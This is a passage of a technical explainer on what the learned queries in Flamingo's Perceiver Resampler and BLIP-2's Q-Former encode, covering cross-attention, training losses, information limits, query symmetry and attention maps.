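# What learned visual queries encode: interpreting the Perceiver Resampler and the Q-Former

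## How learned queries compress an image

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes images and text as input and produces text. Such models caption photographs, answer questions about charts and transcribe scanned pages. Most of them join two networks already trained separately: a vision encoder, which turns an image into a set of vectors, and a language model, which predicts text piece by piece. A smaller network, the connector, converts the encoder's vectors into input the language model can use.

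Some connectors also compress the image. The best known are the Perceiver Resampler, which DeepMind introduced in 2022 with its model Flamingo, and the Q-Former, which Salesforce Research introduced in 2023 with BLIP-2. Each contains a small, fixed set of trained vectors called learned queries (64 in Flamingo, 32 in BLIP-2), which collect information from the vectors that describe the image. The language model has no other access to the image. If a model misreads a street sign, the lettering may have been lost in this step, it may have survived in a form that is hard to extract, or the language model may have received it but not used it. Telling these cases apart, and finding out whether any single query has a distinct function, requires knowing exactly what the queries do.

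### Patches, attention and two ways into the language model

A typical vision encoder cuts the image into small square patches and produces one vector, called a patch feature, for each. A 224 × 224 pixel image with patches 14 pixels wide gives 16 × 16 = 256 patch features. Many encoders add one more vector that summarizes the whole image, for a total of 257. Flamingo's encoder is a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the image instead of cutting it into patches, but it also outputs a grid of vectors, and the term "patch features" covers those too.

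A language model also works on vectors. It looks up a trained vector (an embedding) for each piece of text (a token) and processes the sequence layer by layer. *Building and better understanding vision-language models* (Laurençon, Marafioti and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two ways of giving the model an image. One is to put image vectors into the input sequence next to the text embeddings, where the model handles them much as it handles words. The other is to leave the sequence unchanged and add new layers inside the model that bring information from the image vectors into the text vectors.

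Some connectors don't use queries. LLaVA passes every patch feature through a small two-layer network and keeps one vector per patch, while Qwen2.5-VL first merges each group of four neighboring patches, as an appendix to *Lost in Embeddings* (2025) describes. In both cases, each output vector still corresponds to a known place in the image. A resampler, here, is any module that uses learned queries to compress patch features into a fixed number of vectors. Its outputs lack that correspondence because each one can draw on any patch.

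The operation that makes this possible is cross-attention. Let $x_1, \dots, x_M$ be the patch features and $z_1, \dots, z_N$ the queries, with $N$ usually much smaller than $M$. Three trained matrices produce a query vector $q_i = W_Q z_i$ from each query, and a key $k_j = W_K x_j$ and a value $v_j = W_V x_j$ from each patch. Then

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m=1}^{M} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})}, \qquad o_i = \sum_{j=1}^{M} a_{ij}\, v_j ,$$

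where $d$ is the length of the key vectors. The dot product $q_i \cdot k_j$ measures how well patch $j$ matches query $i$. The exponential and the division turn these scores into positive weights that sum to one over the patches, so $o_i$ is a weighted average of the values. The module passes $o_i$ through one more linear layer and adds the result to $z_i$.

In practice, an attention layer runs this computation several times in parallel, with separate matrices for each run, or "head", so each query produces several averages, each with its own weights. Self-attention is the same operation with queries, keys and values all computed from one set of vectors. In a resampler, it passes information gathered by each query to the others.

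Because $o_i$ is a sum over patches, shuffling the patch features leaves it unchanged. A patch's location can therefore affect $o_i$ only if the vector $x_j$ contains some information about that location.

### The Perceiver's latent array

The design goes back to *Perceiver* (Jaegle, Gimeno and colleagues, 2021), a single architecture meant to handle images, sound, video and three-dimensional point clouds. Self-attention compares every input element with every other, so a 224 × 224 image, which has 50,176 pixels, would need about 2.5 billion comparisons in each layer. *Perceiver* reduces this number with a "latent array", a separate set of trained vectors that supplies the queries while the pixels supply only keys and values. With 512 latents, one cross-attention step needs about 26 million comparisons. All further processing happens among the latents, so the computation it requires doesn't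 depend on the size of the image. For $M$ pixels, $N$ latents and $L$ layers of that processing, the total grows as $MN + LN^2$ instead of $LM^2$.

Jaegle and colleagues recognized that this bottleneck might keep the network from capturing all the detail it needs. They therefore let the latents read the pixels several times, with self-attention layers in between, so that the result of one reading can influence the attention weights in the next. Their best model for ImageNet, a standard image classification benchmark, reads the full image eight times and reaches 78.0% accuracy, against 76.7% for a version with a single reading. However, two or four readings gave no improvement over one, and doing all eight readings before any self-attention gave 73.7%.

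Attention ignores order, so the Perceiver also attaches position information to each pixel, in the form of sine and cosine values computed from the pixel's coordinates. A version that used trained position vectors instead, with no built-in information about the two-dimensional grid, reached 70.9%.

The latent array starts as trained weights that are the same for every input. In the ImageNet model, these weights form a 512 × 1024 array. Jaegle and colleagues compare this starting array to "a learned initial state" in a recurrent network, which updates a running state step by step. After the layers have run, each position in the array holds a vector that depends on the image. In a resampler, the trained starting vector at each position is the learned query, and the vector that leaves the module at that position is the query output.

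A learned query is the starting vector for cross-attention and contains nothing about any particular image. The first cross-attention step adds image content to it, so the vector used to compute the next set of attention weights differs from image to image. A claim that "query 7 encodes color" is therefore about the output of query 7 across many images, and inspecting the trained starting vector would not settle it.

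The Perceiver averages all its latents into one vector at the end and classifies the image from that. Flamingo keeps its latents separate and passes them all to the language model, so it makes sense to ask what each one encodes.

### Flamingo's Perceiver Resampler

*Flamingo* (Alayrac, Donahue and colleagues, 2022) introduces a model that accepts text interspersed with images or videos and continues the text. Its vision encoder and language model are frozen, meaning training leaves their weights unchanged. The Perceiver Resampler connects them and processes an image in the following steps.

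The frozen encoder, a convolutional network called NFNet-F6, turns a 320 × 320 pixel image into a two-dimensional grid of features. It processes each frame of a video separately. The resampler then adds a trained time encoding to every feature to mark which frame it came from, treating a still image as a one-frame video. It adds no encoding of position within the frame. Alayrac and colleagues tried one and saw no improvement. They suggest this is probably because convolutional networks already carry spatial information in their feature channels. Finally, the resampler flattens the grid into a list.

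Now the 64 learned queries, which the Flamingo paper calls latents, enter a transformer with six layers, a width of 1,536 and 16 attention heads. In each layer the latents supply the queries. The keys and values come from the patch features and the latents together. If $X$ stands for the list of patch features and $Z$ for the current latents, the layer computes

$$K = W_K\,[X; Z], \qquad V = W_V\,[X; Z],$$

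where the semicolon joins the two lists end to end. One attention step thus does the work of two. A latent averages over the patches and over its fellow latents at once, and the two groups compete for the same total weight of one. The weights on the patches alone can add up to much less, a point to remember when looking at a picture of them. In the original Perceiver the two operations alternate; Alayrac and colleagues found that joining the lists worked slightly better. A feed-forward network, which transforms each latent on its own, completes the layer.

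The sixth layer produces 64 query outputs, regardless of image resolution or video length. Flamingo trained on eight-frame clips but processed 30 frames at test time, with its time encodings interpolated to fit. Information from a longer video therefore has to fit into the same 64 outputs.

Flamingo feeds these outputs to the language model through new cross-attention layers inserted between its frozen blocks, rather than adding them to the text sequence. In these layers, the text supplies the queries, and the resampler's outputs now supply the keys and values. Each new layer multiplies its result by $\tanh(\alpha)$ before adding it to the text's running representation. The trainable number $\alpha$ starts at zero, and since $\tanh(0) = 0$, the model begins training as an unaltered language model and incorporates visual information gradually.

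The smallest Flamingo, with about 3 billion parameters, has such a layer before each of its 24 language model blocks. The largest, with 80 billion, has one before every seventh block, 12 in all. A text token attends directly only to the image that most recently preceded it, but it can attend to all 64 of that image's outputs at every inserted layer, with new weights each time.

The literature sometimes treats these two components as one. *Connector-S* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of connectors, describes the gated layers inserted into the language model under the heading "Resampler". But the resampler and the gated layers are separate modules with separate weights, so an experiment on the resampler's outputs tests something different from an experiment on the gated layers. The resampler has about 194 million parameters in every version of Flamingo, while the gated layers grow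 from 1.2 billion to 10 billion.

Flamingo is trained only to predict the next piece of text from the preceding text and images. The error signal reaches the resampler through the frozen language model and the gated layers. No term in the objective refers to an individual latent or rewards the latents for differing from one another, so any specialization among the 64 must be a by-product of predicting text.

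### The Q-Former of BLIP-2

Li, Li and colleagues (2023) argued in *BLIP-2* that text prediction alone was too weak a signal to align images with a frozen language model. They put a Querying Transformer, or Q-Former, between the two and trained it in two stages, the first without a large language model.

The body of the Q-Former is initialized with the trained weights of BERT-base, a text model from 2018. Hugging Face's *BLIP-2* documentation gives its default settings as 12 blocks, 12 attention heads and a width of 768. The queries attend to one another through self-attention in every block, and to the patch features through cross-attention in every second block, six times in all. The cross-attention weights start from random values because BERT has no such layers. Unlike in Flamingo, attention among queries and attention to patches are separate steps with separate weights. The Q-Former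 has 188 million parameters, about as many as Flamingo's resampler.

The Q-Former also contains a text transformer, which can encode or generate a caption. It shares its self-attention layers with the transformer that processes the queries, so queries and words can form one sequence and attend to each other. A mask specifies which positions may attend to which. The words have no cross-attention to the image, so they can receive visual information only through the queries.

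The 32 queries produce an output array of 32 × 768 numbers, which Li and colleagues call $Z$. The patch features from the smaller of their two vision encoders, ViT-L/14, form an array of 257 × 1,024, nearly 11 times as many numbers. With the larger one, ViT-g/14, each patch feature has 1,408 entries and the ratio is almost 15. These ratios compare only the sizes of the arrays. How much of the information in them matters is a subject for the theory of bottlenecks.

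In the first stage, the Q-Former trains on image-caption pairs with three losses at once, while the vision encoder stays frozen. The losses are computed with the same Q-Former weights but differ in their attention masks and in how they score the queries.

**Image-text contrastive learning** teaches the module to give matching images and captions similar representations. The mask separates the two sides completely, since otherwise the queries could copy the answer from the caption. The text transformer condenses the caption into a single vector $t$, and the score of the pair is the similarity between $t$ and whichever query output resembles it most:

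$$s(\text{image}, \text{text}) = \max_{1 \le i \le 32} \operatorname{sim}(z_i, t).$$

Here $z_i$ is a query output. Training raises this score for true pairs and lowers it for mismatched pairs from the same batch. For any one pair, the score depends only on the highest-scoring query output, so the other 31 can change without affecting it as long as none of them scores higher.

In **image-grounded text generation**, the module has to write the caption. The mask lets each word attend to all the queries and to the words before it, while the queries attend only to one another. The loss scores only the module's prediction of each successive word. Because the words can't attend to the image patches, any visual information that helps predict the caption has to pass through the queries. Li and colleagues conclude that this forces the queries to capture all the information about the text. The loss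 does push the queries toward that, but how much a trained module captures has to be measured. Their own test measured whether the loss is useful, and found that adding it when fine-tuning for image-text retrieval on COCO, a collection of captioned photographs, raised the share of images for which the right caption ranked first from 84.5% to 85.4%.

The **image-text matching** loss trains the model to classify whether a caption belongs to an image. Nothing is masked, so queries and words can all attend to each other. A two-class linear classifier scores each of the 32 query outputs separately, and the average is the final score. Every query therefore counts equally, whereas the contrastive loss uses only the query that best matches the text. Some of the mismatched pairs are deliberately difficult, with captions that are similar to the image but don't belong to it.

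The second stage connects the Q-Former to a frozen language model. A linear layer projects each of the 32 query outputs to the width of the language model's text embeddings, and the resulting vectors precede any text in the input sequence. This stage drops the contrastive and matching losses, and the Q-Former learns instead from the language model's errors in predicting text, much as Flamingo's resampler does.

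The task depends on the type of language model. OPT, which generates text from left to right, has to produce the caption from the visual vectors. FlanT5 has an encoder that processes the input and a decoder that generates the output. For this model, Li and colleagues split the caption. The encoder receives the visual vectors and the opening words, and the decoder generates the rest.

BLIP-2 also reports an experiment that skips the first stage, leaving the Q-Former with roughly the training signal of Flamingo's resampler. Accuracy on visual questions without task-specific training was substantially lower with both types of language model, and with OPT it fell as training continued. The first stage evidently shapes the queries in ways that affect accuracy, but the experiment removed it entirely, so the results do not show which of the stage's losses were responsible. The experiment also does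 not test Flamingo's own resampler, which was trained on far more varied data and feeds its outputs into the language model differently.

Later models adopted this arrangement. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), an overview of the field, describes it as frozen backbones plus a trainable bridge and says 32 or 64 queries are typical.

### When text reaches the queries

In the standard BLIP-2 model, the queries extract information from the image without access to the user's question. Queries and words can share self-attention in the Q-Former, but of the three first-stage losses, only image-text matching lets the queries attend to text. In the generation task, words can attend to queries but not the reverse, and in the contrastive task neither can attend to the other. In the second stage, the Q-Former receives only the image, even when the language model's input includes a question or the opening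 words of a caption.

The query outputs that BLIP-2 passes to its language model depend only on the image. For the same photograph, the model receives the same 32 vectors whether the user asks about the color of a car or how many people are waiting at the bus stop. Only the language model selects information according to the question. The same holds for Flamingo, whose resampler has no text input. In the Hugging Face settings, text input to the Q-Former is optional and off by default.

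BLIP-2 makes an exception for visual question answering. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned the model for this task, they fed the question into the Q-Former to steer its cross-attention toward the relevant image regions. They also unfroze the vision encoder, which changed the patch features. Findings about the general-purpose BLIP-2 may therefore not carry over to the fine-tuned version.

*InstructBLIP* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2023) compresses an image into 32 vectors, as BLIP-2 does, but makes those vectors depend on the instruction. It starts from a trained BLIP-2 and continues training on 13 datasets recast as instructions with answers. Both the language model and the Q-Former receive the instruction, and its tokens interact with the queries in the Q-Former's self-attention layers. Only the Q-Former is trained during this phase; the vision encoder and the language model stay frozen.

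To test whether this helps, Dai and colleagues trained a version that did not give the instruction to the Q-Former. With FlanT5-XL as the language model, accuracy fell from 70.4% to 63.4% on the illustrated questions in ScienceQA, a set of school science problems, and from 48.4% to 45.9% on GQA, which contains questions about objects and their relations. Neither dataset was used in instruction training. The drop fits the idea that 32 vectors are more useful when they are computed with the question as input. But this evidence is indirect, because the scores measure the performance of the whole system, not what each query output encodes.

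BLIP-2 produces one set of query outputs per image, while InstructBLIP produces a separate set for each instruction. A description of what an InstructBLIP query encodes therefore has to specify the instruction or show that it makes no difference.

For video, Flamingo combines all frames into one list and returns 64 vectors for the whole clip. InstructBLIP runs the Q-Former on each of four frames separately and joins the results, so the number of vectors grows with the number of frames.

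### Idefics2 and the sizes compared

The type of resampler does not determine where its outputs go. *What matters when building vision-language models?* (Laurençon, Tronchon and colleagues, 2024) introduces Idefics2, an open model with 8 billion parameters developed at Hugging Face. Idefics2 uses a Perceiver Resampler, as Flamingo does, but places the outputs in the input sequence, as BLIP-2 does. The outputs appear among the text embeddings at the point where the image occurs, and the language model's self-attention layers process them, with no cross-attention layers inserted into the language model.

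Its resampler also has three layers instead of Flamingo's six, and a two-layer network maps the patch features to the width of the language model before they enter the resampler. Training also adapted the vision encoder and the language model through small add-on matrices (a technique known as LoRA). The queries were therefore learned while both of these models were changing, whereas Flamingo and BLIP-2 kept both frozen.

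How much Idefics2 compresses an image depends on the image's resolution. At 384 pixels, the encoder produces 729 patch features, which the resampler reduces to 64. The model accepts images of up to 980 pixels, and in their later tutorial Laurençon and colleagues report a 77-fold reduction, which corresponds to about 4,900 patches. Users can also have an image split into four crops, which the model processes along with the original. The resampler then produces 64 outputs for each of the five images, or 320 in total.

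Other models vary the design further. According to the same tutorial, Qwen-VL uses only one cross-attention layer between its queries and the patch features. MiniCPM-V 2.6 keeps 64 queries and adds the two-dimensional position encodings that Flamingo's designers had found unnecessary with their convolutional encoder.

The table compares the four models whose architectures this section has traced. InstructBLIP's figures are those it inherits from BLIP-2.

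| Model | Patch features per image | Learned queries | Where the query outputs enter the language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flamingo | Variable; a grid computed from 320 × 320 pixels | 64 | Gated cross-attention layers inserted between its blocks |
| BLIP-2 | 257 | 32 | Front of the input sequence |
| InstructBLIP | 257 | 32 | Input sequence, together with the instruction |
| Idefics2 | 729 at 384 pixels; about 4,900 at 980 pixels | 64 for each image or crop | Input sequence, at the image's place in the text |

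## What the architecture implies about queries and lost detail

In Flamingo and BLIP-2, the resampler computes its outputs from the patch features alone, so some facts about those outputs follow before anyone runs an experiment. Take a photograph of a bus. Let $Y$ be its route number, $X$ the patch features and $Z$ the full set of query outputs. Mutual information, written $I(X;Y)$, is the amount by which knowing $X$ reduces uncertainty about $Y$. By the data-processing inequality, no computation on $X$ can increase it:

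$$I(Z;Y) \le I(X;Y).$$

The query outputs therefore contain no more information about the route number than the patch features do. The two contain the same amount if a reader with unlimited computing power could predict the number equally well from either.

The inequality sets an upper limit on how much information about the image the output can keep, but no lower limit. A resampler that returned the same 64 vectors for every image would satisfy it, and so would one that lost nothing. The inequality also holds for LLaVA's connector, which keeps one vector per patch. It shows that any connector can lose information, but not how much a particular one loses.

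A single query output $z_i$ is part of $Z$, so $I(z_i;Y) \le I(Z;Y)$. If the route number is missing from the output of query 7, it may still be in the output of query 20, or it may be recoverable only from several outputs together.

### Absent, not readable, not used

Mutual information doesn't depend on how hard the information is to extract. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with encryption. Anyone with unlimited computing power could decrypt an RSA message, so the encrypted text has the same mutual information with any label as the plain text, but a practical text classifier would learn almost nothing from the encrypted version.

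Their alternative is to specify the readers. Choose a family $\mathcal{V}$ of predictors, for instance all linear classifiers, where each predictor $f$ turns an input $z$ into a probability distribution over answers. The remaining uncertainty is the average log loss of the best predictor in the family, and usable information is the improvement over predicting with no input at all:

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid Z) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log f[z](y)\right], \qquad I_{\mathcal{V}}(Z \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid Z).$$

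If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible predictor, usable information is ordinary mutual information. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains only linear predictors with Gaussian errors of fixed size, usable information is $R^2$, the share of variance explained, multiplied by the variance of $Y$. A linear probe's score therefore measures the information that a linear predictor can use.

Suppose an output has two entries, each independently $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and $Y$ is whether they match. The output determines $Y$ completely. Yet the logistic regression with the lowest log loss assigns 50% to each answer regardless of the input, so the usable information for logistic regression is zero. A reader that multiplies the two entries gets every answer right. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) makes the general point that a highly nonlinear encoding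 can have high total information and low usable information.

Computation can also create usable information, as decryption does. A linear probe may therefore score higher on the query outputs than on the patch features without violating the data-processing inequality, and a lower score doesn't prove that the resampler discarded anything.

With these quantities, the three possible explanations for a misread route number become distinct claims:

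- The number is *absent* from the query outputs if $I(Z;Y) = 0$. It is partly absent if $I(Z;Y)$ is positive but smaller than $I(X;Y)$.
- It is *not readable* by a family $\mathcal{V}$ if $I_{\mathcal{V}}(Z \to Y)$ is close to zero although $I(Z;Y)$ is not.
- It is *not used* if changing the part of $Z$ that carries the number would leave the language model's answer the same.

Only the last of these is a causal claim, and it concerns one language model answering one prompt. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the language model uses it. A failed probe is evidence only that probes of the same family can't recover the information. The language model may still recover it, since it is far more complex than a linear classifier. A very flexible probe narrows that gap, but the error bound that Xu and colleagues prove for finite-sample estimates grows with the complexity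 of the probe family.

The literature doesn't always distinguish these claims. *Lost in Embeddings* uses "information loss" broadly and acknowledges in a footnote that some of what it measures could be a change of representation instead of true loss.

### Counting numbers as well as vectors

People usually describe compression by counting vectors, or "visual tokens", which ignores how wide each vector is. The table accounts for both the number of vectors and their width. The BLIP-2 sizes come from Li and colleagues, and the rest come from *Lost in Embeddings*, which measured its three models with 576 patch features per image.

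| Connector | Patch features | Connector output | Reduction in vectors | Reduction in numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 (ViT-L/14) | 257 × 1,024 | 32 × 768 | 8.0-fold | 10.7-fold |
| Idefics2 | 576 × 1,152 | 64 × 4,096 | 9.0-fold | 2.5-fold |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 576 × 1,280 | 144 × 3,584 | 4.0-fold | 1.4-fold |
| LLaVA | 576 × 1,024 | 576 × 4,096 | None | None (4-fold increase) |

Idefics2 removes a slightly larger share of the vectors than BLIP-2 does, but its output array is still 40% the size of its input because each output vector is so wide.

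Even this comparison depends on which layer's output is counted. The BLIP-2 row describes the Q-Former's output before the linear layer that resizes each vector to fit the language model. With a language model 4,096 wide, that layer would turn 24,576 numbers into 131,072 without adding information about the image, and the reduction would drop from 10.7-fold to 2.0-fold.

The input count is also inflated. A 224 × 224 image has 150,528 color values, three per pixel, while its patch features from ViT-L/14 contain 263,168 numbers, so some of those numbers must be redundant. Photographs also contain repetition, such as neighboring patches of clear sky that look nearly the same, so a large reduction might remove mostly redundant information. LLaVA's connector quadruples the count but could still lose information if its network mapped different patch features to the same output.

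Numerical precision sets a firm limit on how much the queries can carry. At 16 bits per number, BLIP-2's 32 query outputs hold at most 49,152 bytes, while the uncompressed image takes 150,528 bytes at 8 bits per color value. The Q-Former therefore cannot transmit every possible array of pixels, but most such arrays look like static. We can't tell from these sizes whether it could transmit every photograph, or how much of its capacity it uses.

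### What an average over patches cannot tell apart

Consider one query and two patches, with a single number as the value of each. The first patch has value 4 and receives weight 0.75; the second has value 0 and receives weight 0.25. The result is

$$0.75 \times 4 + 0.25 \times 0 = 3.$$

Listing the patches in the opposite order gives $0.25 \times 0 + 0.75 \times 4$, which is again 3, because each weight depends on the patch's content and moves with it. Cross-attention is therefore order-invariant. An image in which both patches have value 3 also gives 3, because the weights sum to one. This is a collision, meaning that two images with different contents produce the same result for the query.

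A resampler without position encodings of its own produces the same output whatever order the patch features are listed in, so it gets location only from the features themselves. Rearranging pieces of the photograph, however, changes the patch features that the encoder computes.

Jaegle and colleagues tested whether the Perceiver depends on pixel order by shuffling the pixels after tagging them with their positions. Its ImageNet accuracy stayed at 78.0%. A standard vision transformer, which first groups neighboring pixels into patches, fell from 76.7% to 61.7%, and a convolutional network fell from 73.5% to 39.4%.

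Slot attention is a close relative of the resampler. In *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention*, Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues (2020) removed the position information from a slot attention model that predicts the properties of objects in rendered scenes. The model did not need this information to predict categorical properties such as shape and color, but it became clearly worse at predicting where the objects were.

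Averaging can also lose counts. Two red patches and two blue ones have the same average as one of each. *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?* (2018) proves that collections with the same proportions of each feature have the same plain average, and *Improving Attention Mechanism in Graph Neural Networks via Cardinality Preservation* (2019) extends this result to attention-weighted averages. When every image has the same number of patches, proportions determine counts, but a selective query can still lose them. If nearly all its weight falls on patches that show birds, it returns roughly the average bird patch, whether there are four such patches or one.

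Flamingo's resampler partly avoids this limitation. Its keys include a fixed number of latents as well as the patches, so duplicating every patch shifts attention weight from the latents to the patches and changes the output.

More averages make collisions rarer. In the example above, a second head with equal weights would return 2 for the values 4 and 0 but 3 for the pair of threes, which separates the two images. The Q-Former's 32 queries, 12 heads and six cross-attention layers produce 2,304 averages per image, and Flamingo's resampler produces 6,144. Later layers also read the original patch features again using different matrices, so they can separate images that the first layer failed to distinguish. None of this raises the limit set by the size of the final output array.

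*Neural Injective Functions for Multisets, Measures and Graphs* (Amir, Gortler and colleagues, 2023) gives bounds on how many numbers are needed to rule out collisions in a simpler operation, in which a small network processes each element of an unordered collection and the results are summed. For up to $n$ vectors with $d$ real entries each, at least $nd$ numbers are necessary, and $2nd + 1$ are enough with suitable smooth activation functions. For 257 patch features of width 1,024, the lower bound is 263,168, more than ten times what the Q-Former outputs. However, a single number is enough if the vectors come from a countable list. The Q-Former's capacity is therefore far too small if images are treated as points in a continuum, but far more than sufficient if they are treated as digital images, which are finite in number.

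The second answer assumes unlimited precision. Amir and colleagues also prove that none of these sums keeps the distances between outputs within fixed factors of the distances between inputs. Two clearly different collections can have outputs so close together that rounding would erase the difference.

Language models offer a parallel. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that a decoder-only language model almost surely assigns different final vectors to different prompts, even after training. Billions of comparisons across six models turned up no collisions. The final vector therefore almost surely contains enough information to identify the prompt, but the paper's recovery algorithm needs the vectors at every position of a layer. The paper leaves efficient recovery from the final vector alone to future work.

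The theorem covers discrete text and smooth components, so it does not carry over to resamplers. For example, Flamingo's resampler uses squared ReLU, an activation function that fails the smoothness condition. Still, the parallel suggests that complete loss of a detail may be uncommon and very hard to demonstrate. It may be more useful to ask how much detail a specified reader can recover at realistic precision.

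### Query numbers are arbitrary labels

All queries in a resampler share the same weight matrices. Cross-attention and the feed-forward network apply the same operation to each query, and self-attention ignores the order of its inputs. If $R$ is the resampler, $Z_0$ the list of trained starting vectors and $P$ any reordering, then

$$R(P Z_0, X) = P\, R(Z_0, X).$$

Reordering the learned queries reorders the outputs and changes nothing else. Locatello and colleagues prove the same property for slot attention.

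In Flamingo, the language model reads the query outputs through cross-attention, which also ignores their order. Swapping queries 7 and 20 therefore does not change the generated text for any image. Each trained resampler has 64! equivalent versions, about $10^{89}$, all with the same training loss. Random starting values determine which version a training run reaches, so the function of query 7 in one run may be that of query 52 in the next.

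BLIP-2's first-stage losses take a maximum, an average or an attention-weighted sum over the queries, none of which depends on their order. In the second stage, though, the query outputs enter the language model's input sequence in a fixed order. Language models are sensitive to position, so shuffling the outputs of a finished BLIP-2 could change its answers. The second stage still starts with an order that arose by chance in the first.

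"Query 7" is therefore a meaningful name only within one trained model, and perhaps within models derived from it, as InstructBLIP is from BLIP-2. Comparing queries across independent runs requires matching them by what they do. Because the queries share weights, only their starting vectors distinguish them, so two queries with identical starting vectors would produce identical outputs for every image.

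### Whether training rewards a division of labor

Nothing so far implies that different queries carry different information. If they do, the difference must come from training, and some loss functions encourage it more than others.

BLIP-2's contrastive loss depends only on the query output that best matches the caption. The other outputs receive no direct error signal from it, although their queries can still influence the best-matching output through self-attention. That output has to match a single vector that summarizes the whole caption. An output that represented only grass would also match many wrong captions, which the loss penalizes. Different queries could in principle provide the best match for different kinds of caption, but one query that summarizes the entire image would satisfy the loss just as well as several specialized ones.

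In *Hyperbolic Learning with Multimodal Large Language Models*, Mandica, Franco and colleagues (2024) trained their own BLIP-2 on COCO as a baseline for a hyperbolic version. In this baseline, query 31 was almost always the best match across the test set. The number 31 is specific to this training run, and the original BLIP-2 may behave differently because Li and colleagues trained it on a much larger collection of images. Still, the result shows that training with this loss can make the same query the best match in almost every case.

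They then changed the training so that the loss sometimes used a randomly chosen query output instead of the best one, and the wins spread across the queries. In the version with ordinary geometry, the share of images for which the right caption ranked first rose from 69.6% to 72.1%, and the CIDEr score, which measures how closely generated captions agree with human ones, rose from 110.7 to 127.5. Mandica and colleagues conclude that the queries now capture more varied aspects of the image. The scores show that the change helped, but the wins could also have spread because the queries became interchangeable. A randomly chosen output has to match the whole caption by itself, which encourages every query to produce a similar summary.

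The matching loss gives no preference either way. Averaging its linear classifier's scores over the queries is mathematically the same as scoring the average output:

$$\frac{1}{32}\sum_{i=1}^{32} (w \cdot z_i + b) = w \cdot \left(\frac{1}{32}\sum_{i=1}^{32} z_i\right) + b.$$

Any redistribution of information among the outputs that preserves their average leaves this loss unchanged.

Text generation, which also trains Flamingo's resampler, is the most plausible incentive for queries to specialize. Text tokens can attend to all the query outputs, so repeating the same content in each output wastes capacity. This incentive matters only when the text requires more information than a few outputs can supply, and a caption such as "a dog on a beach" probably requires less.

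Slot attention builds competition into the attention step itself. In a resampler, the weights of each query sum to one over the patches. In slot attention, the weights of each patch sum to one over the slots, which are its counterpart to queries:

$$a^{\text{slot}}_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{l=1}^{N} \exp(q_l \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}.$$

The module then rescales each slot's weights and takes a weighted mean of the values. Suppose two queries match a face equally well, and each gives it a weight of 0.9 in ordinary cross-attention. If the first query's exponentiated score for the face triples, its weight rises to about 0.96 and the other's stays at 0.9. Under slot attention, both start with a share of 0.5, and the same change moves the shares to 0.75 and 0.25. A resampler's queries can all give the same patch a high weight, or all give it a low one, because their weights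 aren't shares of a fixed total for each patch, as they are in slot attention.

*When Slots Compete* (2026) describes the process as a learned form of soft clustering, with slots as the cluster centers. Jaegle and colleagues interpreted the Perceiver's latents similarly, but clustering is a looser analogy there because no patch has to belong to any latent.

Locatello and colleagues found that normalizing attention over the inputs, as a resampler does, instead of over the slots substantially reduced performance at separating objects and predicting their properties. The result does not directly apply to resamplers, because the slots in that version could not exchange information, while a resampler's queries can and might learn to coordinate.

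Competition doesn't guarantee one object per slot either. The same paper notes that slot attention has no built-in concept of an object and can group an image by color or region if the task favors it. In one experiment, only one of five training runs gave the background its own slot. Xu, Lan and colleagues (2024) nonetheless chose slot attention over a Q-Former for video in *Slot-VLM*, partly because BLIP-2's queries appeared to overlap.

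### Predictions that experiments can test

These arguments lead to several predictions:

- Shuffling the patch features after encoding should leave the query outputs of Flamingo and BLIP-2 unchanged, apart from rounding. Any location that a probe finds in the outputs must therefore come from the patch features, which makes the same kind of probe on those features a natural baseline.
- If a detail is absent from the query outputs, neither a larger reader nor a retrained language model can recover it from them. If it is only unreadable to linear probes, a more powerful reader should do better. If it is readable but unused, editing it in the outputs should leave the answer unchanged.
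- If the queries divide the work, removing one should damage particular kinds of answer. If they overlap heavily, removing any one should cost little.
- In independent training runs of a Flamingo-style model, similar roles may reappear, but their query numbers should agree no more often than chance.
- If the contrastive loss has settled on one winner, removing that query should harm image-text retrieval far more than removing any other. Captioning should depend on it less, since the language model receives all the outputs.

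## Attention and relevance maps of individual queries

A query's attention weights give one number for each image patch, so researchers can lay them over the image as a heat map. These maps are the obvious way to check whether different queries attend to different parts of the image.

### Raw attention in BLIP-2

Each of the Q-Former's 12 attention heads produces a map for each of the 32 queries, so one cross-attention layer yields 384 maps per image. In an appendix to *Slot-VLM*, Xu and colleagues show the full set for two images. In these maps, the same query attends to different regions in different heads, and a few queries usually account for most of the visible attention within a head. Xu and colleagues found "no obvious evidence" that the queries had learned separate meanings.

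A query whose map looks empty may still carry information, so the concentration in a few queries is easy to misread. Each query's attention weights sum to one, so every query has the same total attention. A map can look empty because the query spreads its weight thinly, or because most of the weight falls on the encoder's extra summary vector, which doesn't correspond to any location in the image.

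Xu and colleagues saw a similar pattern in their own Q-Former, which they trained on video with eight queries per frame. Each query mixed content from several places, and most places received attention from a couple of queries. In their slot attention version, individual slots roughly isolated a man's body, his head, a barbell and the background. Part of this contrast comes from how attention is computed, since slots compete for each patch and a Q-Former's queries do not.

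The slot version also answered more questions correctly. On MSVD-QA, a set of questions about short videos, it scored 73.4% and the Q-Former version scored 70.9% when both used only the branch that processes individual frames. Adding a second branch, which follows changes over time, widened the gap to 74.9% against 69.6%. But the Q-Former version did worse with both branches than with either one alone, and Xu and colleagues suspect that the outputs of the two branches were hard to align. The wider gap is therefore weak evidence that separate meanings help.

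*ELIP* (2025), a paper on image retrieval, also shows BLIP-2's attention. It averages the 32 maps into one, which hides any difference between queries.

### Tracing a word back to the patches

Raw cross-attention maps show where the queries attend in the image, but not what the language model does with the query outputs. *DeCo* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduces R-GAE, a method that covers both steps. It adapts an earlier technique for explaining transformers so that it works on models that generate text.

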